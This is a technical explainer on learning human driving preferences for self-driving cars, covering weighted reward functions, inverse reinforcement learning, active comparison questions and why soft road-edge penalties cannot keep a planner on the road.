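# Learning human preferences for autonomous driving: safety, legal compliance and the limits of what users may specify

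## What a driving objective is and how people's preferences enter it

Preference learning for autonomous driving is a branch of robotics in which engineers use data from people to set how a self-driving car chooses between manoeuvres. Physics and traffic law leave many of these choices open, such as how closely to follow, how hard to brake and when to change lanes. Research groups at universities, carmakers and their suppliers have worked on the problem since the 2010s, using recorded drives, people's answers to questions about simulated drives, or both. They hope to make cars drive in a way that suits the people inside. But the numbers that represent a preference for brisk driving can also affect how close the car comes to other vehicles and to the edge of the road.

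A car joining a motorway from a slip road beside a lorry can ease off and merge early, behind the lorry, or accelerate and merge late, in front of it. If the gaps are large enough, both manoeuvres are safe and legal, and so are dozens of variants with slightly different paths and speeds, so the car needs some way to rank them.

A trajectory is the path and speeds that a car follows, or could follow, over the next few seconds. The planner is the part of the driving system that generates candidate trajectories and picks one. *Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) describes a Volkswagen planner that evaluates about 4,000 candidates in every planning cycle. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) presents DrivoR, a camera-based planner from the supplier Valeo that uses 64.

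To pick among them the planner needs an objective, which most papers call a reward function: a rule that gives each trajectory a score, which the car tries to make as high as possible. The usual objective is linear. Engineers draw up a list of features, which are measured properties of a trajectory such as its speed or its distance to the lane centre, and attach to each feature a weight, the number that sets how much it counts. In symbols:

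R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙΦₙ(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, Φ is the list of its feature values, each summed over time, and w is the list of weights. The dot product multiplies each feature value by its weight and adds the results.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that merging behind the lorry has a speed of 0.7 (as a share of the limit), a closeness to the lorry of 0.2 (where 1 would be contact) and a roughness of 0.1, while merging in front has 1.0, 0.4 and 0.5. With weights of 1 for speed, −1 for closeness and −0.5 for roughness, merging behind scores 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.45 and merging in front scores 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.35, so the car goes behind. If the weight on speed is doubled, the scores become 1.15 and 1.35, and the car goes in front. In this framework, a person's preference is a set of weights. Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change the ranking, because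 only their proportions matter. This is why *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) caps the overall size of the weight list at 1.

### Seven features

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) uses a list of seven features that is fairly typical of the academic work.

| Feature | What it measures | What it stands for |
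|---|---|---|
| Lane centre | Shrinks exponentially as the car moves away from the middle of its lane | Lane keeping |
| Road edge | Shrinks exponentially as the car moves away from the edge of the road | Lane keeping, and staying on the road at all |
| Heading | How well the car's direction lines up with the road | Lane keeping |
| Other cars | Distance to other cars | Collision avoidance |
| Speed | Grows with the car's speed | Efficiency |
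| Right lane | Favours the right-hand lane | A driving convention |
| No reversing | Counts against backward motion | Excluding an absurd solution |

The road-edge feature is largest at the edge, so it needs a negative weight to keep the car away. The no-reversing feature is useful because automatic search can produce trajectories in which the car reverses. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, show a computer-generated trajectory in which the car leaves the road and then drives backwards.

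Katz and colleagues define their collision feature as −exp[−(7(x_r − x_h)² + 3(y_r − y_h)²)], where x is position across the road, y is position along it, and the subscripts r and h mark the robot car and the human-driven car. The value is −1 when the two cars are at the same position and rises towards 0 as they separate. "Collision avoidance" here is therefore a graded measure of closeness, with no special value for contact.

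Traffic law is mostly absent from such lists. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) uses five similar features that "attempt to encode safety and traffic rules", but according to a footnote, the simulation does not model the rules explicitly, so a suitable weighting of the features has to take their place. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) give a longer list of what a full objective would have to cover: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on everyone outside. They also object to features like the lane-centre one, because staying in the middle of a lane is a hint about how to drive well and not a reason anyone travels. The hint is wrong in some situations, such as when a pedestrian is behaving erratically at the roadside.

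Newer test suites measure lane keeping more leniently. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), the second version of NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned trajectories on recorded traffic scenes, penalises lane keeping only when the car stays more than 0.5 metres from the centreline of its route for 2 seconds, and does not apply this penalty at intersections.

### Measuring comfort

Comfort has no feature of its own in Basu and colleagues' list. Two drives with the same average speed, one smooth and one full of stabs at the brake, can come out level. Other researchers supply what is missing with acceleration, the rate at which speed changes, and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard did so in their 2015 work on learning driving styles from demonstration, and seven of the twelve features in the Volkswagen planner describe motion in this way, acceleration and jerk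 among them. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) has a simple version for a trajectory of N time steps, each lasting Δt:

f_jerk = (1/N) Σ ((a_t − a_{t−1}) / Δt)²

The formula divides the change in acceleration from one step to the next by the time between the steps, squares the result and averages the squares. Squaring makes a jolt that is twice as sharp count four times as much.

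Knox and colleagues point out that an objective that rewards progress but omits passenger comfort may well produce high acceleration and jerk, because it penalizes neither.

Including comfort crudely does not help much either. The benchmark's founding paper, *NAVSIM* (2024), compares acceleration and jerk with fixed thresholds, so a trajectory either passes or fails. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) ran a range of current planners through the benchmark, and they failed the comfort test in only 0.14% of cases. Because nearly every trajectory passes, the score does not distinguish a gentle drive from a merely tolerable one. In a related simulator, the same paper found a planner whose average peak jerk along the direction of travel rose by 0.136 m/s³ after further training, with no detectable change in its comfort score when the surrounding traffic did not react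 to the car.

Jerk is also only a proxy for what passengers feel. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like. Even if the stop is safe, the passenger briefly does not know whether the driver has seen the obstacle, and a formula based on acceleration does not account for that uncertainty.

### Why engineers learn the weights

Many engineers set the weights by hand. Knox and colleagues asked teams that had published driving objectives how they had arrived at them. All eight teams that described their process had written down a linear objective and then adjusted weights or features by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This is difficult because the features come in different units, and there is no obvious way to weigh a metre of distance from a lorry against a metre per second of speed. Weights tuned until one algorithm behaves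 well in one test may also produce different behaviour in a situation nobody tried. The abstract of *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* describes hand tuning in general as tedious for the expert and says the results tend not to generalise.

Rosbach and colleagues tested whether learning from human drives could improve on weights tuned by a motion-planning expert. They let an algorithm adjust the expert's weights to match recorded drives, then compared both versions with a human's driving on separate test segments. The learned weights brought the planner's choices 22% closer to the human's on straight segments and 4% closer on curves. These gains over the expert are modest, but the algorithm also improved greatly on random starting weights, which require no expert. The recordings came from static environments with object recognition switched off, so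 the comparison did not test how the car treats other traffic. It also measured only how closely the planner matched a human drive, not whether a passenger would have liked the ride.

Basu and colleagues give a different kind of reason. They write that what a robot should optimise for is "ultimately not up to its designer" and should be up to the end-user. This is hard to dispute for comfort, but much less clear for the distance to other cars, because the people in those cars also have a stake. Knox and colleagues count pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents and regulators among those whose interests an objective ought to reflect.

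DrivoR's scoring network predicts separate scores for factors such as collisions, road departures, progress and comfort. The weights on those scores can be changed after training, so one user might favour safety and comfort and another faster progress. Kirby and colleagues used this to produce a more cautious version, which did better on safety and comfort but made less progress. Nothing in the mechanism stops someone from changing the weights to favour progress over safety.

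Even when the weights are learned, designers still choose the features. To measure what this choice can miss, Katz and colleagues asked 15 licensed drivers to compare pairs of simulated trajectories. They fitted weights for four hand-written features (lane, speed, heading and collision avoidance), then let a neural network add one more feature learned from each person's answers. For 14 of the 15 drivers, the extra feature improved predictions of their later choices by between 2% and 21%, so most of them cared about something that the four features did not capture.

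### Three uses of human data

Data from people can shape a driving system in three ways, which differ in what the system ends up containing.

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce recorded human driving without inferring an objective, so there is no list of weights to inspect afterwards. A model trained on many recorded merges will produce a similar merge. DrivoR trains its trajectory generator this way, adjusting only the candidate closest to what the human driver did so that it matches more closely. Its scoring network learns from the NAVSIM benchmark's formula instead. Human driving therefore shapes the options the car considers, and the benchmark's designers set the standard for choosing among them. Copying can fail in new situations. Bıyık and colleagues imagine someone demonstrating how to merge in front of a few ordinary vehicles. The car later meets an aggressive driver,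 follows the demonstrations faithfully, and has an accident.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the objective that would explain observed behaviour. If a driver repeatedly merges behind a lorry when the gap in front was open, the algorithm infers that the driver puts a high weight on keeping a distance from other vehicles, relative to speed. The planner can then apply that weighting on roads where nobody recorded a drive. Rosbach and colleagues' method, which uses inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people drive roughly as they would like to be driven. Basu and colleagues doubt this because people in their earlier work said they wanted a car that drove like them but actually preferred a more defensive one.

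Comparisons, in which a person says which of two trajectories is better, avoid that assumption. The person need not be able to perform the manoeuvre, or even know beforehand what they want. A statistical model then treats each answer as a slightly error-prone report of which trajectory scores higher and adjusts the weights to fit. However, each answer carries at most one bit of information, and people cannot usefully answer some questions. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of asking whether someone would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph. They recommend starting with demonstrations to get a rough picture of the person's preferences, then refining it with comparisons.

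Basu and colleagues tried to learn more from each question by also asking which feature was most responsible for the choice. Ten students answered 20 questions with this addition and 20 without it. When they later saw the resulting driving, they chose the version trained with the extra question 74% of the time. The sample was small, and the students were judging a simulated car from the outside. Every trajectory on offer was the best one under some "plausible" objective, and the researchers had already excluded objectives that, for instance, encouraged the car to crash. This matters for safety because the participants could express preferences only within the range of objectives the researchers considered reasonable.

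### Penalties, constraints and who is in charge

One of the two ways to build such a limit into the car itself is to use a soft penalty, which is a deduction from the score like the one for closeness to the lorry. A large enough gain elsewhere, such as in speed, can outweigh it.

A hard constraint rules out any trajectory that violates it, however well that trajectory scores. For example, if the car must stay within the drivable area (the surface on which it may legally drive), it cannot take a short cut across the verge, no matter how much time that would save.

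Basu and colleagues' road-edge feature works as a soft penalty. The Volkswagen planner combines soft penalties with a separate set of constraints, picking the highest-scoring trajectory that satisfies them. Rosbach and colleagues therefore write that the weights shape driving style "without compromising safety", which holds to the extent that the constraints are correct and complete.

The NAVSIM score sits somewhere in between. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) writes it as

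score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

where NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying in the drivable area, TTC for time to collision, EP for progress and C for comfort. The three terms in the bracket trade off against each other as in any weighted objective. The two in front multiply the whole, so that leaving the drivable area brings the score to zero whatever the progress. Hitting a stationary object only halves it, as Zhu and colleagues note. And a zero is still just a score. A planner that predicts these terms from camera images, as DrivoR does, can predict them wrongly, and then a trajectory that deserved a zero stays in the running.

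How serious such an error is depends on who is driving. A person must supervise a driver assistance system, so a driver who sees the car pulling out too close to the lorry is expected to brake or steer. In driverless operation, no human driver is responsible, and a passenger in the back seat who dislikes the merge has no duty to correct it and often has no pedal to brake with.

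## How demonstrations and comparisons are turned into weights

A planner uses a set of weights to choose a trajectory, and learning reverses this process. When a driver merges behind a lorry, or a passenger says they would have preferred that, an algorithm looks for weights that would make the choice sensible.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took driving as an example of a task whose aims are hard to trade off in a formula, and tried learning from an expert on a simulated highway. They assumed that the expert was maximising a weighted sum of known features. Their algorithm looks for a way of driving that matches the expert's total for each feature, such as speed or closeness to other cars. Because the score is the weights times these totals, a car that matches them does about as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, even if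 the algorithm never recovers the weights.

In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues applied the idea to real traffic. They used more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from Pittsburgh taxi drivers to learn how undesirable drivers find different stretches of road, based on features such as road type and number of lanes. Taxi drivers take different routes between the same two places, so no single set of weights makes every recorded route the best one. Ziebart and colleagues therefore used a model in which drivers are more likely to take better routes but sometimes take worse ones. Much of the later work on driving preferences uses some version of this model.

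### The noisy-choice model

The model gives every available trajectory a probability that grows with its score:

P(ξ | w) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Σ exp(βR(ξ′))

The left-hand side is the probability that a person with weights w chooses trajectory ξ. R is the weighted sum of the trajectory's features. The sum in the denominator runs over every trajectory ξ′ that the person could have chosen, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably people act on their preferences. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the trajectory with the highest R.

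The exponential form comes from maximising entropy. Suppose an engineer knows only the average of each feature over a set of recorded drives. Many probability distributions over trajectories have those averages, and the engineer chooses the one with the highest entropy because it requires the fewest assumptions beyond them. The engineer finds it by maximising −Σ P(ξ) ln P(ξ) while holding the averages fixed. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln P(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) + constant, where w contains one multiplier for each feature. Taking exponentials of both sides gives the model above, with β absorbed into the weights.

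When a person chooses between only two trajectories, A and B, the formula simplifies:

P(A chosen | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

The probability that the person picks A depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. With β = 1, it rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher and 95% if A scores 3 points higher. Since β multiplies the weights, doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β. Either change leaves the ranking of trajectories the same but lowers the predicted rate of mistakes. Direct preference optimisation, a way of fine-tuning language models that researchers later adapted to driving models, starts from the same formula.

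### Updating on one answer

The algorithm starts with a belief, which is a probability for each possible set of weights, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) · p(w)

The update multiplies the old probability of each set of weights by the chance that a person with those weights would have given this answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

A simple example with invented numbers uses two features, progress and clearance (the room left around other vehicles). The user is either cautious, with weights (1, 3), or hurried, with weights (3, 1). The two types are equally likely at the start, and β = 1. Trajectory A has features (0.9, 0.3), so it makes good progress but passes close to other cars. Trajectory B has features (0.5, 0.8). The user picks B.

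| User type | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of picking B | Belief before | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (1, 3) | 1.8 | 2.9 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.69 |
| Hurried (3, 1) | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.166 | 0.31 |

The probability of "cautious" rises from 0.50 to about 0.69. The rise is limited because, according to the model, a hurried person would also pick B a third of the time. Two more answers of the same strength would raise it to 0.84 and then 0.92.

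In real applications, weights vary continuously instead of falling into two types, so the algorithm keeps a large sample of possible weight lists. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) used 1,000 in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*.

### Updating on a demonstration

A demonstration fits the same scheme, except that the driver chose from every physically possible trajectory, and the model's denominator has to cover them all. No computer can list them, so algorithms usually work with a sample of candidates.

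Many methods skip the full belief and look only for the weights that make the recorded drive most probable. With β = 1, the slope of the log-probability with respect to the weights is the recorded feature values minus the average that the current weights predict. Suppose the current weights are the hurried ones, A and B are the only options, and the driver takes B. The weights predict average features of about (0.77, 0.47), but the driver produced (0.5, 0.8). The algorithm lowers the weight on progress and raises the weight on clearance, and repeats this process until the predicted feature totals match the driver's, as Abbeel and Ng wanted.

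Bıyık and colleagues take a shortcut in DemPref, their method for combining demonstrations with comparisons. Their starting belief is

p(w | demonstrations) ∝ exp(β_D w · ΣΦ(ξ_D)) · p(w)

where ξ_D is a demonstration and the sum runs over all of them. This keeps the numerator of the noisy-choice model and leaves out the denominator. It therefore favours weights that give the demonstration a high score, even if those weights would score some other trajectory higher still. The shortcut is crude, but its only job is to give the later questions a reasonable place to start. Bıyık and colleagues also set β_D at just 0.02, which treats a recorded drive as much weaker evidence, point for point, than an answer to a question.

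### Choosing the next question

Random pairs of trajectories make poor questions because once the algorithm has a rough estimate of the user's weights, it can predict most of the answers. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), the algorithm designs each question itself. It generates a scene, including the starting positions and the other car's movements, and computes two trajectories for the user's car.

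Their criterion is volume removal. In the table above, the two products add up to 0.54 before rescaling, so the answer "B" removed 0.46 of the original probability. If the user had picked A, the products would have added up to 0.46, removing 0.54. The algorithm scores each possible question by the smaller of its two removals, here 0.46, and asks the question with the highest score.

*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), a dissertation that describes the method in detail, proves that choosing questions one at a time by this criterion removes at least 95% as much volume as the best possible strategy would with about a third as many questions. The proof ignores errors from sampling and imperfect optimisation.

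The volume removal criterion can favour a question whose answer reveals nothing about the user's preferences. The criterion is highest when both answers are equally likely, and showing the same trajectory twice makes them equally likely. In the worked example, comparing A with A scores 0.50, higher than the 0.46 for comparing A with B. Bıyık and colleagues proved that such a question is always among the best by this criterion. In practice, the optimisation often stops before reaching one and selects two different trajectories that are hard to tell apart.

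Their question about merging at 24.9 or 25.1 mph has much the same defect. If the car's starting estimate is that the user's ideal speed lies anywhere between 20 and 30 mph, this question cuts the range exactly in half. It would be an excellent question if people could perceive a difference of 0.2 mph, but they can't, so they guess. Asking about 22 or 28 mph would cut the range at the same point, and passengers could tell the options apart.

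*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proposed a criterion that takes this into account, and DemPref uses it. The information gain of a question is

I = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. The first term is large when the algorithm cannot predict the answer. The second is large when the user, whatever their weights, would find the choice close to a coin toss. A good question has a high first term and a low second one. For A against B the two terms are about 0.995 and 0.864, so the expected gain is 0.13 bits. For A against A both are 1 and the gain is zero. Although a comparison can carry up to one bit, a perfectly ordinary one may carry only about an eighth of that, which helps to explain why these methods need dozens of questions.

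Information gain lacks a guarantee like the one for volume removal, but Bıyık and colleagues prove two other results about it. First, collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields at least as much information as the reverse order, because the algorithm can ask better questions when it already knows something, while a demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives. Second, if each question carries a penalty, such as for the user's time, the algorithm should stop once the penalty for the best remaining question exceeds the information expected from it.

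Computing a good question also takes time. Bıyık and Sadigh proposed preparing questions in batches, ten at a time in their experiments, so that the user waits less often. However, the later questions in a batch cannot be based on answers to the earlier ones.

### Experiments with simulated and real users

Sadigh and colleagues tested volume removal on simulated users, each with a hidden set of weights on five driving features (road edges, lane keeping, speed, heading and closeness to the other car). They measured how closely the learned weights matched the direction of the hidden ones, on a scale from 0 for the starting belief to 1 for a perfect match. The method did significantly better than one that did not choose its questions actively, and better than one that picked from a fixed list of prepared questions. After 200 questions the learned weights were close to the true ones. Because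 the users were simulated, this is evidence about the mathematics more than about how many questions a car could reasonably ask its owner.

The real users in the follow-up study each answered ten questions. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, the driving produced by their learned weights and by two altered versions, one changed slightly and one changed a lot. They preferred the driving from the learned weights, which suggests that ten answers can lead to driving people find reasonable. But most users ended up with very similar weights. Sadigh attributes this to the features and the simulator. The study's design may also have contributed, since everyone started from the same reference belief and had only ten answers to move away from it.

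Bıyık and colleagues simulated the same kind of driving task to see how much a demonstration helps. The algorithm got as close to the hidden weights with one demonstration and 10 questions as with 30 questions and no demonstration. Three demonstrations helped more than one only during the first 10 questions. These conditions were ideal, though, because the simulated driver produced each demonstration by optimising the same objective the algorithm was trying to recover. In a simulation of a robot arm, three demonstrations were worse than one. Bıyık and colleagues think this happened because the demonstrations on that task were poorer, and several poor examples make the algorithm confident in the wrong weights.

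The main user study of DemPref, which combines demonstrations and comparisons, used a real robot arm, not a car. Fifteen participants trained the arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a block. Each trained it once using inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations, and once using DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions. They judged the DemPref-trained arm better at the task and said they would rather use DemPref again. They did not find DemPref easier to use, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

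In several cases the other arm did not try to reach the target. The demonstrations had led the algorithm to put too much weight on avoiding the block, so when the block stood closer to the arm than in training, the penalty for going near it outweighed the reward for reaching the target. A car with the same fault might wait indefinitely on the slip road for a gap. The study probably overstates the advantage of comparisons for driving, because the arm failed partly because participants found it hard to steer with a keyboard, and most people are much better at driving a car.

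A separate study compared the two ways of choosing questions, volume removal and information gain. Fifteen people answered questions in the driving simulator and in a simulator of a robot that throws objects into baskets, and twelve people answered questions with the real arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half chosen by each method, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the driving simulator, those questions also included fewer pairs that people could not tell apart. At the end, people preferred the car trained by information gain, although no one in these studies rode in a car.

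### Asking for reasons

Basu and colleagues also asked students which feature mattered most to each choice, and they model the answer as another noisy choice. The probability that a person names a feature grows exponentially with the feature's weight times the difference between the two trajectories on that feature.

In the worked example, A and B differ by 0.4 on progress and by 0.5 on clearance. Again with a coefficient of 1, a cautious person would name clearance as the reason for their choice 75% of the time and a hurried one 33% of the time. If the user who picked B says clearance was the reason, the probability that the user is cautious rises from 0.69 to 0.84.

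Part of that increase is spurious because the model counts much of the same evidence twice. B makes less progress than A, so someone who picked B could hardly have named progress as the reason. Basu and colleagues chose to treat the two answers as independent, but they mention a stricter version that would check the reason against the choice. The problem is less serious with their seven features because several reasons could explain the same choice.

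They prepared 7,000 questions in advance by combining 19 objectives with 40 traffic scenes. They had left out objectives that reward crashing, so the results show how well the method distinguishes between acceptable driving styles, but not what it would do if a user's answers indicated an unacceptable one.

When nothing restricts the trajectories to plausible ones, the information-gain criterion can produce strange questions. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the user must choose between a trajectory in which the car leaves the road and reverses and one in which it repeatedly hits another vehicle. This question scores well on the criterion because the answer shows whether the user minds collisions more than leaving the road, but it reveals almost nothing about how someone likes to be driven. Katz and colleagues switched to a method much like Basu's, in which each trajectory is the best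 one under some plausible set of weights and the two sets of weights differ clearly.

Basu and colleagues first tested their approach on simulated users with 20 different sets of true weights, asking up to 40 questions. Asking for reasons brought the learned weights closer to the true ones, and the resulting driving came closer to what the simulated user would consider best. In the later study, ten students each compared the results in ten new scenes. They rated the car trained with reasons higher on every item, including whether it had "the right combination of safety and efficiency". The researchers did not measure collisions or distances to check that rating.

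### Features that nobody thought to include

The near-identical weights in Sadigh and colleagues' study could mean that people want much the same thing from a car, or that the features were too coarse to capture differences between them. Katz and colleagues' experiment favours the second explanation. With four hand-written features, the answers of 14 of the 15 drivers led to almost the same best trajectory. With an extra learned feature for each driver, the trajectories began to differ.

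The researchers trained each network on 70 of a driver's answers, used another 30 to pick the best versions, and tested those on 75 further pairs. For one driver, the new feature favoured a position just to the left of the other car. But the network's only input about that car was its distance, which does not show whether the car is ahead or behind. When the researchers added an input for whether the gap was opening or closing, they found that the driver preferred to be in front. Even a learned feature therefore depends on which inputs the designers give the network.

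One driver in this study often chose trajectories in which the car went backwards. With the hand-written features alone, the best trajectory for that driver began in reverse, which was consistent with the answers the algorithm had received. With the learned feature added, the best of 10,000 candidate trajectories stayed on the road and avoided the other car for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was a different driver, the only one whose choices the learned feature had not helped to predict. The study used a single scene in which one other car always made the same lane change, so a success rate of 14 out of 15 is not reassuring.

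Other researchers have tried to reduce the dependence on hand-written features. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) built features from demonstrations and tested them on a new stretch of simulated highway. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) kept the hand-written features but replaced the weighted sum with an objective that can be almost any smooth function of them. This objective can represent, for instance, someone who prefers a moderate gap to either a small or a very large one. However, it can't be summarized as a short list of weights, and the method is practical only with a small number of features.

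### Many weights fit the same answers

Even with the right features, more than one set of weights can fit the same answers. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to every score or rescaling all the weights leaves each preference unchanged.

If two features always rise and fall together in the scenes a user sees, the user's answers can't be used to tell which one they care about. Suppose the closer trajectory is also the faster one in every question. Someone who keeps rejecting it may dislike speed or closeness, and the car should behave differently in each case when it has to pass close to a cyclist at low speed. Actively chosen questions reduce this problem by varying such features separately, but only in scenes that the simulator can produce.

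Sadigh's dissertation also points out that the true objective may not be a weighted sum of the chosen features, in which case no number of answers will recover it. If the learned score of every trajectory is within some margin δ of its true score, the learned score of the person's true favorite is at most 2δ below the top learned score, because the error can lower the favorite's score by at most δ and raise the top-scoring trajectory's by at most δ. Sadigh uses further comparisons to estimate the margin, then searches within it for the worst case.

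The dissertation applies this to the car's model of other drivers. A plan that relies on the driver in the next lane giving way may be safe if the prediction is exactly right, but a small departure from it can cause a collision. The same applies to a passenger's preferences, because a planner that treats the learned weights as exact fails to account for the other trajectories inside the margin.

### Doubts about the noisy-choice model

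How much an algorithm should conclude from an answer depends on β, which varies with the kind of question. In a pilot study, Basu and colleagues estimated β at 1.6 when people only compared trajectories and at 5.65 when they also gave a reason. The trajectories in the questions that asked for a reason differed on fewer features, which may have made them easier to compare. In the worked example, the choice of B would put the probability of "cautious" at 0.78 with the lower value and at 0.98 with the higher one. An algorithm will produce far too confident estimates if it assumes too high a β and waste questions if it assumes too low a one.

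The model also assumes that people's mistakes are random, but some are systematic. In the DemPref paper, Bıyık and colleagues cite research in which people facing risky situations consistently leaned towards caution or risk, even when this did not serve their interests. Demonstrations can mislead in a similar way if people want a car that drives more calmly than they do. The algorithm cannot distinguish a consistent bias from a real preference, so it learns the bias. The Gaussian-process method does not solve this, because it replaces the exponential with the normal distribution but still assumes that errors are random.

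Making the model more realistic sometimes helps. Bıyık and colleagues added an "about equal" option, with a threshold below which people cannot perceive a difference, and their simulated users gave fewer wrong answers. Basu and colleagues let simulated users reply "I don't know" to the question about reasons. Allowing the reply improved learning, but building it into the model, so that the algorithm could account for it when choosing questions, made learning much worse. For one set of true weights, the probability that the algorithm assigned to the right answer after 40 questions fell from 0.016 to 0.003. Basu and colleagues had expected the opposite and suspect that volume removal interacts badly with the more detailed model.

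Finally, the model assumes that people have stable preferences before anyone asks. In the study comparing volume removal with information gain, Bıyık and colleagues first had participants rank the features, described in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. This is a fair way to compare two algorithms, but it gives participants the consistency that the model assumes. A passenger who has never thought about how to rank speed against clearance may well give answers that shift from one question to the next, and the algorithm would treat those shifts as noise.

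## Why a weighted objective cannot guarantee that the car stays on the road

Even if a passenger answered every question consistently and the algorithm recovered their weights exactly, the car could still drive across a verge. The road edge is only one feature in the weighted sum, so gains on other features can outweigh the loss from crossing it.

A hypothetical objective gives 2 points for each second saved and deducts 10 for each metre the car strays off the road. If cutting a corner saves 3 seconds but puts the car half a metre off the road, the shortcut gains 6 points and loses 5. It scores 1 point more than staying on the road, so the planner takes it.

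An engineer who notices this might raise the penalty to 13 points per metre. The same shortcut now loses 6.5 points, for a net score of −0.5, so the planner stays on the road. But if the car can save the same 3 seconds by straying only 0.4 metres, it loses 5.2 points, for a net score of 0.8. The original half-metre excursion also has a positive net score if it saves more than 3.25 seconds, for instance by getting the car past a van blocking the lane. Even at 100 points per metre, a 5-centimetre excursion that saved 3 seconds would have a positive net score.

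The weight needed to keep the car on the road depends on how fast the gain from leaving it grows with the distance strayed. If the car never gains more than 12 points of saved time per metre strayed, any weight above 12 keeps it on the road. But nobody knows that rate in advance for every road, and it can be very large where driving slightly onto the verge is enough to get past an obstacle.

The shape of the penalty matters too. If the engineer squares the distance, as the jerk formula squares changes in acceleration, no finite weight will keep the car on the road. With a gain of 12 points per metre and a penalty of k points per square metre, the score for straying d metres is 12d − kd². The score is highest at d = 6/k, which is 46 centimetres for k = 13, 6 centimetres for k = 100, and above zero for any finite k. The road-edge feature in Basu and colleagues' list may have a different flaw.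 If the formula treats both sides of the edge alike, the penalty is heaviest on the line and lighter a metre beyond it.

### What on-road answers leave out

So far we have assumed that the weights are known. An algorithm that has to learn them from comparisons may have no evidence about the weight on staying on the road.

The noisy-choice model uses only the difference between the two trajectories' scores. With the off-road term written separately, that difference is

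R(A) − R(B) = w_off · (Φ_off(A) − Φ_off(B)) + Σ wᵢ · (Φᵢ(A) − Φᵢ(B))

Here Φ_off is the distance off the road, w_off is its weight, and the sum runs over all the other features. If both trajectories stay on the road, both values of Φ_off are zero, so the first term is zero whatever the value of w_off. The chance of each answer is therefore the same for a person who would lose 1 point per metre off the road, a person who would lose 1,000, and a person who likes driving on the verge.

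Bayes' rule then multiplies the probability of every possible w_off by the same number, and rescaling cancels it out. For any given values of the other weights,

p(w_off | answers, other weights) = p(w_off | other weights)

However many answers users give, the algorithm's probability distribution over w_off remains the prior its designers chose. Asking users for their reasons doesn't help, because Basu and colleagues' model of those reasons also multiplies each weight by a difference, and the difference for w_off is zero here.

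A user's answers about speed and comfort can even rule out a heavy penalty for leaving the road, without any question about that penalty. Some methods cap the overall size of the weight list at 1, usually measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the answers show that the weights on speed and comfort are about 0.8 and 0.5, their squares add up to 0.89, so the off-road weight can be no larger than √0.11, or about 0.33.

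Demonstrations contain a little more evidence. A driver who stayed on the road could have left it, and the full noisy-choice model accounts for that. As long as the current weights predict some off-road driving, the update makes w_off more negative. But if no recorded drive leaves the road, a more negative value always fits slightly better, and the value at which learning stops depends on the algorithm's settings, so the demonstrations show that leaving the road is bad but not how bad. The algorithm does not learn even that if it approximates the alternatives with a sample that contains no off-road trajectories, or if it leaves out the alternatives altogether, as the shortcut in DemPref does.

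More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied which objectives remain possible even with unlimited data of various kinds. They point out that this remaining ambiguity is harmless if every objective that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Two objectives that differ only in w_off may well produce the same driving on an open road, but they produce different driving when a van blocks the lane and the verge is free.

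Basu and colleagues' feature list partly avoids the problem by measuring closeness to the edge of the road. This varies even when the car stays on the road, so answers about on-road driving help to set the feature's weight. But those answers only show how a passenger feels about driving 30 centimetres from the verge instead of 60. The algorithm assumes that the same formula holds off the road, although it has no answers about driving there.

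Showing people trajectories that leave the road would establish that they want the car to stay on it, but not how large the penalty for leaving it should be. It would also mean relaxing filters like the one Basu and colleagues used against crash-seeking objectives.

### Making the penalty too large to outweigh

An engineer could reply that the size of the penalty need not come from passengers. The objective could apply a fixed penalty to any departure from the road, however short, and make it so large that no gain could outweigh it. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), which trains a simulated car to follow requests such as "drive fast", uses a large collision penalty intended to ensure that avoiding collisions "dominates all other driving objectives during learning".

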